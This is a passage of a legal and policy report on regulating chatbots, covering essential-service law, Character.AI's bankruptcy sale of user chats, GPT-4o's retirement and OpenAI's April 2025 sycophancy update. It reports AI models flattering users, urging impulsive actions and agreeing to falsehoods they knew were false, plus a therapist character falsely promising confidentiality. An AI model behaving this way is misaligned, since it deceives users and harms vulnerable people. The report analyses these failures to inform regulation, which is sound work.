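Disability law also makes institutions justify restrictions. Under the Title II rule, a public body that claims meeting the web standard would be an undue burden must consider all its available resources and give its reasons in writing. Legislators could do something similar before restricting a chatbot feature. For example, the memory rule in New York's S9051B would be particularly hard on a teenager with a brain injury who uses an assistant as a memory aid. Legislators might have added an exception if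 they had been required to consider the rule's effect on disabled users first.

Companies have more freedom than public bodies to take a tool away. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, these laws gave disabled people who relied on the model no clear right to keep it.

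## Chatbots as essential services: what is owed when one is withdrawn

Electricity and telephone companies have less freedom than OpenAI to stop providing something people rely on, because the law treats their services as essential and makes them plan for continuity. Two withdrawals in 2026, OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in February and Character.AI's bankruptcy in October, help to show whether similar duties would suit chatbots.

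### What essential-service law requires

In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices that Chicago's grain warehouses charged. Grain traders could hardly avoid using the warehouses, and the Court reasoned that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control. Utility law has since developed six main duties.

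| Duty | Electricity or telephony | Equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve | Supply anyone in the area who pays and follows the rules | Accept any eligible user on published terms |
| Equal treatment | Do not discriminate unreasonably between similar customers | Give the same model to people who pay the same price |
| Price control | Get a regulator's approval for prices, especially where there is a monopoly | Limit subscription fees |
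| Reliability | Maintain the network and keep spare capacity | Meet standards for availability |
| Outage reports | Tell the regulator about major failures | Report long outages and sudden losses of quality |
| Orderly exit | Give notice, and often get permission, before ending a service | Warn users, let them export their data and help them move |

The duty to serve has limits. For example, a power company can disconnect a customer who doesn't pay or who tampers with the meter. The duty most relevant to withdrawing a chatbot is orderly exit. Under the US Communications Act, a telephone company generally needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before it stops serving a community.

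Nearly 30 British energy suppliers went out of business in 2021 and 2022, but their customers kept their electricity. In most cases the regulator, Ofgem, appointed another supplier to take over. This works because one company's electricity is the same as another's. A regulator could not move Character.AI's users to a competitor so easily, because the competitor would not have the same characters.

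### Is a general-purpose assistant essential?

Legislators deciding whether a service is essential usually consider how many people use it, how much they depend on it and whether they have an alternative, though there is no single legal test.

ChatGPT easily passes on scale, with more than three times the number of EU users needed for the Digital Services Act's strictest tier.

People's dependence on chatbots varies widely. For most people, an hour without ChatGPT causes only minor delays, such as a late email, whereas a power cut can stop a ventilator. But a man with a brain injury who uses ChatGPT to understand hospital letters may struggle without it. Providers can also encourage dependence, so heavy reliance does not always show that a service deserves protection.

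Of the criteria for an essential service, ChatGPT is weakest on lack of substitutes. Its users can open Claude or Gemini within a minute, whereas most homes have only one electricity connection. But a new assistant won't have the user's saved memories and past conversations. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, cites research suggesting that people who cannot take their data elsewhere may become locked in, with less power to negotiate when prices or services change.

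ChatGPT is not yet essential in the way electricity is. The case for calling it essential would be stronger if its main competitors disappeared, or if people needed an assistant to deal with their bank or claim benefits. GPT-4o and Character.AI are even less essential to society as a whole, but some of their users thought nothing could replace them. Losing a service can hurt people even if the public can manage without it.

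### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the platform would close unless a suitable buyer came forward. It kept billing subscribers and said only that it intended to warn them before changing paid features. Users could still export their data or delete their accounts.

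Character.AI planned to sell its assets free and clear of claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such sales are common in bankruptcy because buyers pay more if they don't inherit the seller's debts and lawsuits, but Character.AI's assets included its users' conversations.

US bankruptcy law generally bars a company from selling personal information in breach of its own privacy policy unless a consumer privacy ombudsman has been able to review the sale and the court approves it. At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the official who oversees bankruptcies chose the privacy expert Lucy Thompson (Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*). Thompson can advise the court but cannot veto a sale.

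The states had also set nine conditions for any sale. Character.AI's standard contract for bidders left out all of them, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The company then accepted an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed a day earlier.

On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed sale of Character.AI users' chats, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The sale would cover more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. The chats were linked to IP addresses and, for users whom Character.AI had flagged, to risk scores. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy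 policy or delete data when users asked, and could resell the data. The attorneys general wanted the court to reject these terms and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should also pause the sale of the AI models, because the company might have built them from data it had no right to collect. Jones quotes a character that posed as a therapist and promised a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

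The judge let the opening bid stand on condition that Character.AI named the bidder's backer, which was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million. Disney will separately pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around 31 December.

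If the court approves the sale, the platform will stay open and the buyer will receive users' accounts, characters and chat histories. The sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s. This meets one of the states' main demands, but it depends on Character.AI knowing who is under 18. The company may transfer the chats of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. The buyer will also get the models, including anything they learned from children's conversations. Unless someone deletes the excluded data, it will remain with the bankrupt company.

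When a company sells a companion chatbot, continuity conflicts with privacy for adult users. They can keep talking to the companion only if their past conversations go to an owner they didn't choose. Before the sale closes, the company could ask each user whether to transfer, export or delete their chats.

Bankruptcy law gives patients extra protection. When a hospital goes bankrupt, the court normally appoints an ombudsman to monitor the quality of care, and a trustee who closes the hospital must try to transfer its patients. Character.AI probably doesn't count as a health care business, even though some of its characters claimed to be therapists.

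### GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. The dates below come mainly from Wu's study.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o, which becomes ChatGPT's default model |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces it, and OpenAI restores GPT-4o for paying users after protests |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will retire the model |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT for ordinary users |
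| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI removes the version for developers that matched ChatGPT's GPT-4o, but keeps an older one |
| 3 April 2026 | Business and education customers lose it in their custom chatbots |

OpenAI (2026) gave three main reasons for the second withdrawal. It had improved the personality of newer models and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

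The 0.1% figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. If ChatGPT had 500 million daily users, 0.1% would be half a million people. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) also notes that OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so its share among people who could choose it must have been higher.

OpenAI also had a safety reason to prefer the newer models. According to Wu, the company described GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance".

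Researchers have studied the protests mainly through online posts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes grief and a sense of betrayal after the first withdrawal. One user, who called the chatbot Hugh, regretted not getting to say goodbye. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares reactions in Japanese and English. A Japanese user reported crying all morning, while some English speakers complained about the new model's uneven performance.

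Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to classify them. Users expressed attachment, but they also questioned whether the newer models were adequate replacements and whether OpenAI had made its decisions reasonably.

People who post under a protest hashtag aren't a representative sample of GPT-4o's users, and some may have posted hundreds of times. These studies show that some people were badly upset, but not how many or for how long.

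A protest also doesn't prove that a model was good for its users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself. That may be a good reason to withdraw the model, but not to do so abruptly. Doctors usually reduce the dose of a habit-forming drug gradually before stopping it.

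OpenAI gave ordinary users 15 days' notice that it was retiring GPT-4o. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use the model in custom chatbots for another seven weeks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A company with staff and software to reorganise may need more time than most individuals, but someone who had talked to the model every night for a year might also have needed longer.

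### What users were owed

Neither provider had to keep its service running. The table compares the existing duties with what an essential-service rule might have added.

| | Existing duties | Character.AI under an essential-service rule | GPT-4o under an essential-service rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No general minimum period in the United States; reasonable notice of harmful changes to consumers in the EU | A fixed period before any closure, with money set aside to pay for it | Perhaps three months, unless the model was dangerous |
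| Export | A right to a copy of personal data in the EU and some US states | A choice to transfer, export or delete before the sale | Chats and memories in a form that other assistants can use |
| Continuity | None | A plan for another company to run the platform temporarily | A transition period for individuals as well as businesses |

The EU's Digital Content Directive is the closest existing rule. A provider that changes a digital service must have a valid reason set out in the contract. If the change harms a consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the provider must explain it in advance, and the consumer can generally cancel within 30 days without penalty. A subscriber who missed GPT-4o might have used this right to cancel ChatGPT, but not to keep the model.

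Exporting conversations has a similar limit. A user can download every conversation with Hugh and give the file to another chatbot, which may then refer to the same jokes and the same birthday. The new chatbot will still answer differently from Hugh, because the file doesn't contain the model.

### The nearest European rules

The Digital Services Act regulates how very large services operate, not whether they continue. ChatGPT is one of 28 services in the Act's strictest tier, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT's additional duties begin in January 2027, too late to apply to either withdrawal of GPT-4o.

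These duties could still affect future model changes. A provider must assess its risks every year and before it introduces a function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Replacing a model that millions of people confide in might qualify, in which case OpenAI would have to consider the effect on users' mental well-being before the switch. This applies only if the Act's risk duties cover ChatGPT's conversations, which the Commission has not yet decided.

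The Act prohibits manipulative interface design on online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, but not on search engines. Because ChatGPT is classified as a search engine, OpenAI must address manipulative design in it only as part of its general duty to reduce risks.

Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, large companies in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing are usually "essential entities". Search engines are "important entities", a second group that authorities mainly investigate after signs of a violation. NIS2 defines a search engine in much the same way as the Digital Services Act, so ChatGPT may count as one and fall into this second group. OpenAI's services for developers might separately count as cloud computing.

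Companies in both groups must prepare backups and plans for recovering from failures. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. These rules would help if a cyberattack made ChatGPT unavailable for a day, but they would not apply to the planned retirement of a model, because a company's decision to end a service is not a security incident.

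### Proposals to treat AI as a public utility

Some legal scholars want to apply utility law to digital services. In *The New Utilities* (2018), K. Sabeel Rahman argued that governments should consider a service's economies of scale, the activities that depend on it and its users' vulnerability to its owner. Rahman wrote mainly about internet platforms, but a leading AI model has similar features. It is very expensive to build, thousands of other products may use it, and its owner can change the terms.

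Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman applied this approach to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They proposed rules against discrimination between customers and limits on companies that control one part of the industry, such as cloud computing, while competing in another. They also supported a public option, in which the government provides AI resources alongside private ones.

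These rules would help a company that rents a model more directly than a person who chats with one. For example, they could stop a developer from cutting off a small companion app to promote its own. Price control would currently do less for ChatGPT's users, because ChatGPT has a free version. A low price cap might encourage OpenAI to earn more from advertising.

US legislators would probably have to pass a new law to impose the full set of duties. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that broadband companies offer an "information service", so the FCC could not regulate them as it regulates traditional telephone companies. If internet access isn't a utility under federal law, a chatbot that people reach through the internet is unlikely to be one.

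### When refusing service is right

A strict duty to serve could prevent providers from cutting off dangerous users. In one case, a California judge kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked. Under such a duty, the user might have argued that he was entitled to the account. Utility law's exceptions for unpaid bills and tampering don't fit this situation, so a rule for chatbots would need an exception for credible threats. Users who lost access by mistake would also need a way to appeal.

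Requiring a regulator's permission to withdraw a model could keep a harmful one in use. If OpenAI had needed permission to replace the overly flattering GPT-4o in April 2025, the flattery would have continued during the review. A workable rule would let a provider withdraw a dangerous model immediately and explain its reasons afterwards. The provider might exaggerate the danger to save money on an unpopular model, so a regulator should be able to examine its evidence.

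Utility law can also protect the companies it regulates. For decades the FCC allowed the telephone company AT&T to stop customers from connecting other companies' equipment to its network. OpenAI could afford lawyers, spare computing capacity and a compliance department more easily than a new competitor. A government that relied on ChatGPT for public services might also hesitate to punish OpenAI.

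Keeping an old model available also uses computers that could serve more people with a newer model, and staff must continue to fix the old model's security faults. OpenAI could instead publish a retired model for users to run themselves, but it could not recall the model if it proved dangerous.

### What essential-service law and the Digital Services Act require

The answers in the first column hold if legislators apply traditional utility duties to a chatbot. Those in the second are for a chatbot in the Digital Services Act's strictest tier, and hold if the Act's risk duties extend to conversations.

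| Duty | Essential-service law | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Honesty about being an AI and about competence | No. It mainly requires clear prices and terms. | Partly. Disclosure may be a way to reduce risk. |
| 2. No manipulation or cultivated dependence | No | Partly. The provider must reduce risks to well-being. |
| 3. Testing before release | Partly, for reliability but not for what the chatbot says | Partly. The provider must assess certain new functions first. |
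| 4. Monitoring and incident reports | Partly. It must report outages. | Partly. Yearly assessments and audits, but no general reports of individual harms. |
| 5. Change control | Partly. It may need permission to end a service, but not to change a personality. | Partly, if a change could have a critical impact on risks |
| 6. Crisis response | No | Partly. A protocol may be necessary to reduce a known risk. |
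| 7. Liability and remedy | Partly. Customers can complain to a regulator, but utilities often limit their liability. | Partly. Users can seek compensation for violations. |
| 8. Continuity and access | Yes | No |

### A duty to plan the exit

Legislators could require orderly exit without imposing price control or a general duty to serve. Large US banks already have to file plans for how they could fail without causing wider damage. A chatbot provider above a certain size could file a similar plan explaining how it would warn users, export their data and pay for a final few months of service. The money would have to be kept out of reach of other creditors, since a bankrupt company may have none left when users need it.

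The threshold should reflect how people use a product as well as how many users it has. A companion app with 50,000 devoted users may cause more distress by closing than a translation tool with five million. Small companies could have a lighter duty, with a month's notice and a working export button. They should also have to stop selling annual subscriptions once they decide to close.

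## One model update judged under every category

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI then published two accounts of the mistake, including the doubts its testers had raised. The update is a good case for comparing the legal categories because these accounts show what the company did at each stage and when someone else might have stepped in.

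### How the update went wrong

The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updates a model. Staff first train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

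The April update combined several changes, including adjustments to memory, more recent data and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the thumbs data probably pushed the model further towards flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this as a general problem with sycophantic models, whose answers can exploit the quirks of human evaluators without being any better.

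OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. But the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

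The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from monitoring and user feedback that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

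OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not drawn attention to this one because it expected the change to be small. These promises address the right failures, but they are voluntary.

### Sycophancy in current models

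OpenAI made clear progress on sycophancy with its next major model, GPT-5. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

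OpenAI later added tests for emotional reliance and signs of psychosis or mania to its standard pre-release checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports tests of emotional reliance designed for under-18s, in which the model did better than its predecessor. But the commercial pressure remains. In October 2025, after the protests over GPT-4o, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like the old model, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

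Outside researchers still find a lot of sycophancy. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays users who press for the answer they want over five messages. One anxious user, for example, wants help justifying manipulating test data before a performance review. A chatbot fails if it gives in without good reason or offers unearned praise. The eight models failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra failed 27%. The researchers deliberately made the scenarios difficult, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

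Nearly all of those failures came after the chatbot's first reply, and failures are more common in longer conversations. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated a mistaken user who argues for up to 25 turns. When the user insisted on a false fact, four commercial models asserted it in 25% to 51% of cases within five turns and in 65% to 97% within 25. These figures include a few cases in which the model did not know the right answer to begin with.

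Few of the failures came from a lack of knowledge. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. DeepSeek V4 Pro eventually agreed with a user that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors, although its reasoning had identified that agreeing would be a lie. If a law let providers test one question at a time, the tests would miss many of these failures.

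Reducing sycophancy can also make a chatbot cold. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell to 3%. But in separate emotional-support scenarios, the rate at which it failed to respond properly to what the user had shared rose from 1% to 16%. A prompt written to keep the model both accurate and warm cut sycophancy to 8% without making it colder, though the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, but warned of "wet blanket" responses. A regulator that measured only sycophancy could therefore reward a change that made a chatbot worse at emotional support.

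Newer models are not reliably less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. Sycophancy also varies between providers. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic of ten models, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the most. Anthropic's own audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.052 because each company uses its own test and scale.

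It is less clear how much ordinary sycophancy harms people. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research in which AI systems validated users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. But validation may not change what people do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants which way they were leaning on choices such as how to invest or share money, and let some of them consult a chatbot before deciding.

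The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but people who consulted it moved away from their initial leanings on average, probably because it also told them something useful. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. A deliberately more sycophantic version did not have this moderating effect, but its users' choices were no more extreme than those of people who had no chatbot. These were brief chats about set tasks, so the findings are weak evidence about a person with delusions who talks to ChatGPT for weeks. The findings are a reason to concentrate legal duties on long, personal conversations.

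### The same mistake in December 2026

Suppose OpenAI made the same mistake in December 2026 with an update to its current model.

Entertainment law would impose the fewest duties. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT as fiction, and a company that does offer a flattering character as fiction need not test it, withdraw it or report what happened. An attorney general could act if the company had deceived its customers, for instance by advertising the chatbot as impartial.

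Product liability would require nothing specific of OpenAI before the release or during those few days. It might help an injured user afterwards, if the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product. Someone whose psychosis worsened that weekend could use OpenAI's own account to argue that the company knew about sycophancy, heard a warning from its testers and had a safer version available. In strict-liability cases, California courts also let plaintiffs cite later repairs, such as the rollback, as evidence. Federal courts generally exclude repairs as proof of a defect, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. The plaintiff would still have to connect the injury to a few days of use.

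Medical-device law would require the most before release, but in practice it doesn't cover ChatGPT while OpenAI disclaims medical use. If it did, OpenAI would need a new submission to the FDA or an approved change control plan. The plan would catch the update's excessive agreement only if it included a test for it, and OpenAI had no such test in April 2025. A device maker that rolled back an update to reduce a health risk would generally have to report the withdrawal to the FDA within ten working days. If it left a dangerous version in use, the FDA could order a recall.

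The EU AI Act covers ChatGPT. Its disclosure rule would not help, because users already know ChatGPT is an AI. The ban on manipulation would probably not apply, since OpenAI did not set out to manipulate anyone and most users suffered no significant harm. The Act's rules for the most capable models are more promising. They would require OpenAI to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, and they would let the EU's AI Office demand information or require the company to restrict the model. Flattery may not count as a systemic risk, but the case for including it is stronger when it reaches hundreds of millions of people at once.

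California's first companion law, SB 243, would require a crisis protocol but would not address flattery. From January 2027, New York's S9051B will prohibit sycophancy towards minors and users of unknown age, and the state's attorney general could seek penalties. From July, California's Adam's Law will require a risk assessment before a provider releases a substantially modified companion to children. But OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle, so it might have decided in good faith that it did not need an assessment.

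The laws on AI therapy in Utah and Illinois may not cover ChatGPT, and their compulsory rules don't address a chatbot that suddenly becomes more agreeable. Utah also lets providers file a safety policy, which would require testing, but OpenAI has little reason to file one. Licensing boards have no power to suspend a model update, though they could suspend a human therapist who began to endorse every client's suspicions.

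Disability law treats ChatGPT as assistive technology for some of its users, but it does not require OpenAI to check what the chatbot tells them, including the update's flattery, which a screen reader would have read aloud correctly.

Utility law does not cover ChatGPT, and a change of personality would probably not count as an outage. The Digital Services Act may do more from January 2027, when OpenAI must assess new functions likely to have a critical impact on risks. The Commission could investigate and fine OpenAI for failing to do so. But as under Adam's Law, OpenAI would first have to recognise that a small update mattered.

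In most of these categories, only OpenAI could act before Monday. Courts and regulators rarely move that fast, so protection against a fault like this one has to come mainly from testing before release. But a general duty to test would not be enough, since OpenAI tested the update in several ways and still missed the problem. The law would have to require tests for sycophancy specifically. It should also require the company to record its testers' doubts and explain why it released the model despite them.

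### The eight categories compared

The table shows what each category requires of the chatbots it covers, including under laws that have passed but not yet taken effect. A duty marked "Required" may have minor exceptions. "Partly" means the law covers only some situations, places or risks. Three categories have two rows each because their duties vary.

| Category | Does it cover ChatGPT? | 1. Honesty | 2. No manipulation | 3. Testing | 4. Monitoring | 5. Change control | 6. Crisis response | 7. Liability | 8. Continuity |
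|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | No | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Consumer product | Disputed in the US, yes in the EU | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Required | Absent |
| Medical device | Not while OpenAI disclaims medical use | Required | Partly | Required | Required | Required | Partly | Partly | Partly |
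| EU AI Act, lighter tier with model rules | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| EU AI Act, high-risk | Only in listed uses, such as reading emotions from voices | Required | Partly | Required | Required | Required | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Companion laws, adults | Probably in California | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent | Required | Required | Absent |
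| Companion laws, children | Probably | Required | Required | Required | Partly | Required | Required | Required | Absent |
| Licensed profession | Doubtful | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Assistive technology | For some users | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Essential service, utility law | No | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly | Required |
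| Essential service, Digital Services Act | Yes, but perhaps not its conversations | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent |

Lawyers could dispute several of these marks:

- **Consumer product, change control.** EU law holds a company liable for a defective update but doesn't make it assess the update first.
- **Medical device, crisis response and continuity.** Regulators can insist on a crisis protocol, but no general rule specifies one. Only the EU requires notice before a maker stops supplying a device that patients depend on.
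- **EU AI Act, testing and monitoring in the lighter tier.** These marks reflect the rules for powerful models, which apply to OpenAI because it develops its own. A companion app on a rented model would get "absent" for both.
- **Companion laws, children.** The row combines the strongest duties from California and New York, so a child in either state gets less than the full set.
- **Licensed profession.** The marks are for Utah's compulsory rules and would be higher under its optional policy.
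- **Assistive technology.** Apart from liability, the marks concern accessibility, not the quality of the chatbot's advice.
- **Digital Services Act.** Every "partly" depends on whether the Commission applies the Act's risk duties to ChatGPT's conversations.

Every category provides some form of liability or remedy, and most require some honesty. General consumer law already contained both, so legislators could extend them to chatbots fairly easily. Neither would have done much about the April update, because its users knew they were talking to an AI and few could have proved an injury.

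Continuity is the rarest duty, since only utility law requires it in full, and ChatGPT isn't a utility. A full ban on manipulation is almost as rare. It protects only children and, in New York, users whose age is unknown.

Medical devices, high-risk AI systems and children's companions are the only categories that fully require both testing and change control. A provider can avoid each with a single decision: disclaiming medical use for the first, discarding the tone of users' voices for the second, or no longer admitting under-18s for the third. The AI Act's lighter tier is much harder to avoid, but it requires far less before release.

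Avoiding a legal category is sometimes acceptable, because it can remove the danger the law addresses. A company that escapes Adam's Law by no longer offering untested companions to children does this, but one that only changes "treats anxiety" to "supports wellness" leaves the danger unchanged.

### Triggers based on actual use

Legislators could prevent such escapes by basing duties on how people use a chatbot. Once enough people used a product for mental-health support, its provider would have to test it for that purpose, however the provider advertised it. This duty would surely apply to ChatGPT. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than a million people who talk to it about suicide each week.

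The main objection is privacy, because a provider would have to analyse intimate conversations to count them. These often contain health data, which *Reaching the last mile?* notes is subject to stricter safeguards in the EU. But large providers already analyse conversations, as OpenAI did to estimate how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A provider could classify a random sample automatically and give the regulator only the totals, so no official would need to read anyone's chats.

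A provider might also refuse to talk to sad people in order to stay below the threshold. The law could remove this incentive by counting all the requests people make, including those the chatbot refuses.

### Layered duties

Another option is to impose the same basic duties on the provider of every chatbot above a modest size, regardless of its legal category. These would include disclosure, a crisis protocol, tests for sycophancy in long conversations, incident reports and a check before each update. Providers would have further duties if they admitted children, sold long-term companionship or claimed to treat an illness. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to test its April update for sycophancy even if no one had decided what kind of product ChatGPT is.

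Companies can fairly object that layered rules multiply paperwork. One chatbot might face similar tests from three regulators, which would be hardest for a small firm. Regulators could reduce the burden by accepting each other's evidence. The EU's 2026 amendments move toward this by directing the Commission to identify AI Act duties that device law already satisfies. A small company that rents a model could also rely on the developer's tests and examine only what it has added, such as a persona or memory.

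The basic layer would need a common measure of sycophancy, which providers do not have. If that measure were a single public test, companies could train their models to pass it without making them more honest in other conversations. For this reason, Pulipaka and colleagues warn against using their benchmark as a training target. An independent auditor could keep some test scenarios secret and replace them regularly.

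### A duty of loyalty to users

The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that companies entrusted with people's data should owe them duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. A chatbot provider with a duty of loyalty could not design its product to work against the user. Utah's optional policy already contains a version of this duty.

Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that such companies also owe duties to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. This is a serious problem if the law leaves the conflict unresolved, but legislators could state that users come first in specified cases, such as when a provider chooses what to reward in training. Doctors at for-profit hospitals already work under a similar rule.

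Loyalty is also vague, and many people enjoy a warm chatbot, but a chatbot can be warm without flattering them. In an example from Pulipaka and colleagues, a manager is angry about a missed deadline and suspects that a colleague caused it on purpose. A good reply acknowledges the anger and explains that the delay doesn't prove intent.

A duty of loyalty may burden providers less than they fear, because Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But the duty would not have prevented the April mistake, since OpenAI thought it was giving users what they wanted. It would matter more if a company discovered such a fault and kept the update because people were spending longer in the app.

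### Primary care, supplements and yoga

Cooper and colleagues looked for standards between strict device rules and ordinary consumer law. They interviewed 24 experts in technology, ethics, policy and clinical care, and read more than 100 US policy documents. They then compared well-being chatbots with four familiar things:

| | Like a product | Like a service |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees relief for a specific problem | Over-the-counter drug | Primary care provider |
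| Promises only general improvement | Nutritional supplement | Yoga instructor |

A chatbot in the top row would have to be safe and effective, and one that resembles primary care would also have to refer people it cannot help. In the bottom row, the experts worried less about whether the chatbot works than about people using it instead of treatment or friends. They also wanted each tool to have an "active ingredient", a method with proven benefits, such as cognitive behavioural therapy. ChatGPT has none when people use it just to relax. The April update illustrates the risk, because a thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer but not that it helped them.

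This scheme has the same weakness as the FDA's, because a provider could choose the lightest standard by guaranteeing nothing. A conversation with one chatbot can also move from small talk to self-harm within a minute, and Cooper and colleagues accept that their four types don't solve this. But they propose some standards for every chatbot that people can use for well-being, whatever its provider promises. Each should recognise suicidal thoughts and make effective referrals, handle other crises, direct people to more suitable care and be truthful about its limits. These standards would fit well in a basic layer of duties.

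The experts disagreed about whether benefits for many people can justify grave harm to a few. A psychiatric nurse gave the example of lamotrigine, a bipolar disorder drug that causes a serious and possibly fatal skin reaction in roughly one in 1,000 patients. Patients may reasonably accept that risk after a clinician explains it. ChatGPT's users had no such choice in April, when the model changed overnight without warning.

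### Rules for model developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates the developers of the most powerful models, defined as those that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model, and normally tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The law also protects certain whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

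SB 53 would have done little about flattery. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Its whistleblower protection would probably not have covered a tester who complained that GPT-4o felt slightly off.

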